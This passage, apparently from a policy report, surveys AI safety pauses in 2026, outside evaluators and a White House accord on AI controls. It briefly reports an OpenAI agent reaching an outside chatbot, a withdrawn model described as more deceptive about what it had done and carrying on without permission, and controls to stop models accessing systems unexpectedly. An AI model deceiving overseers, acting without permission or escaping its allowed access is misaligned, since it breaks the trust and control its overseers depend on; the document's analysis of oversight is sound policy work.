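Companies have also stopped work voluntarily. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after its agent reached the outside chatbot in September. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, but without internet access during frontier training.

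The pause was short but useful. OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few connections it had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the July attack, found several more vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. OpenAI repaired software, tightened security on its networks and informed the suppliers, but it alone decided when it was safe to resume.

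OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and carried on with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation protected customers but didn't stop development, since the company hoped to train new models from the same base.

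Anthropic paused earlier in the process. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying that the delay would last at least six weeks and did not respond to any incident. Its main purposes were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

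Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei wrote, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued, so the delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems.

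Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, to keep the model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), Amodei suggested that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but considered a general halt to AI development neither workable nor desirable.

The gap between 14 days and 60 shows how competition weakens voluntary measures. A company that waits alone falls behind, whereas a legal waiting period would delay every company it covered. UNN attributes the shorter wait partly to pressure from investors, and Anthropic had listed its shares that month. Developers in countries without such a law would still gain ground, so a long national waiting period would be difficult to maintain without an international agreement.

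### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

A pause or a safety case is more credible if outsiders can see the evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would allow outside assessments during training and development. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR independently evaluate its models and safety practices. An evaluator working inside a company can read internal records and question staff while a run is still under way.

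Access alone does not give evaluators authority over a training run. Unless its agreement provides otherwise, METR can criticise a run but not stop it, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary act on their findings. Companies would find government evaluators harder to dismiss, but a government that wants its own companies to outcompete foreign ones may be too lenient.

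On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI) agreed to a voluntary accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord does not require government approval for any training run.

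The following month a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Congress had not yet made such reports compulsory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an industry standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports.

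The companies and the task force met on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

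An independent committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by that same day. The auditors would therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due, and a board could review compliance with rules it had just received. Each company also hires its own auditor. The accord would be much stronger if the task force chose the auditors, billed the companies and published the findings.
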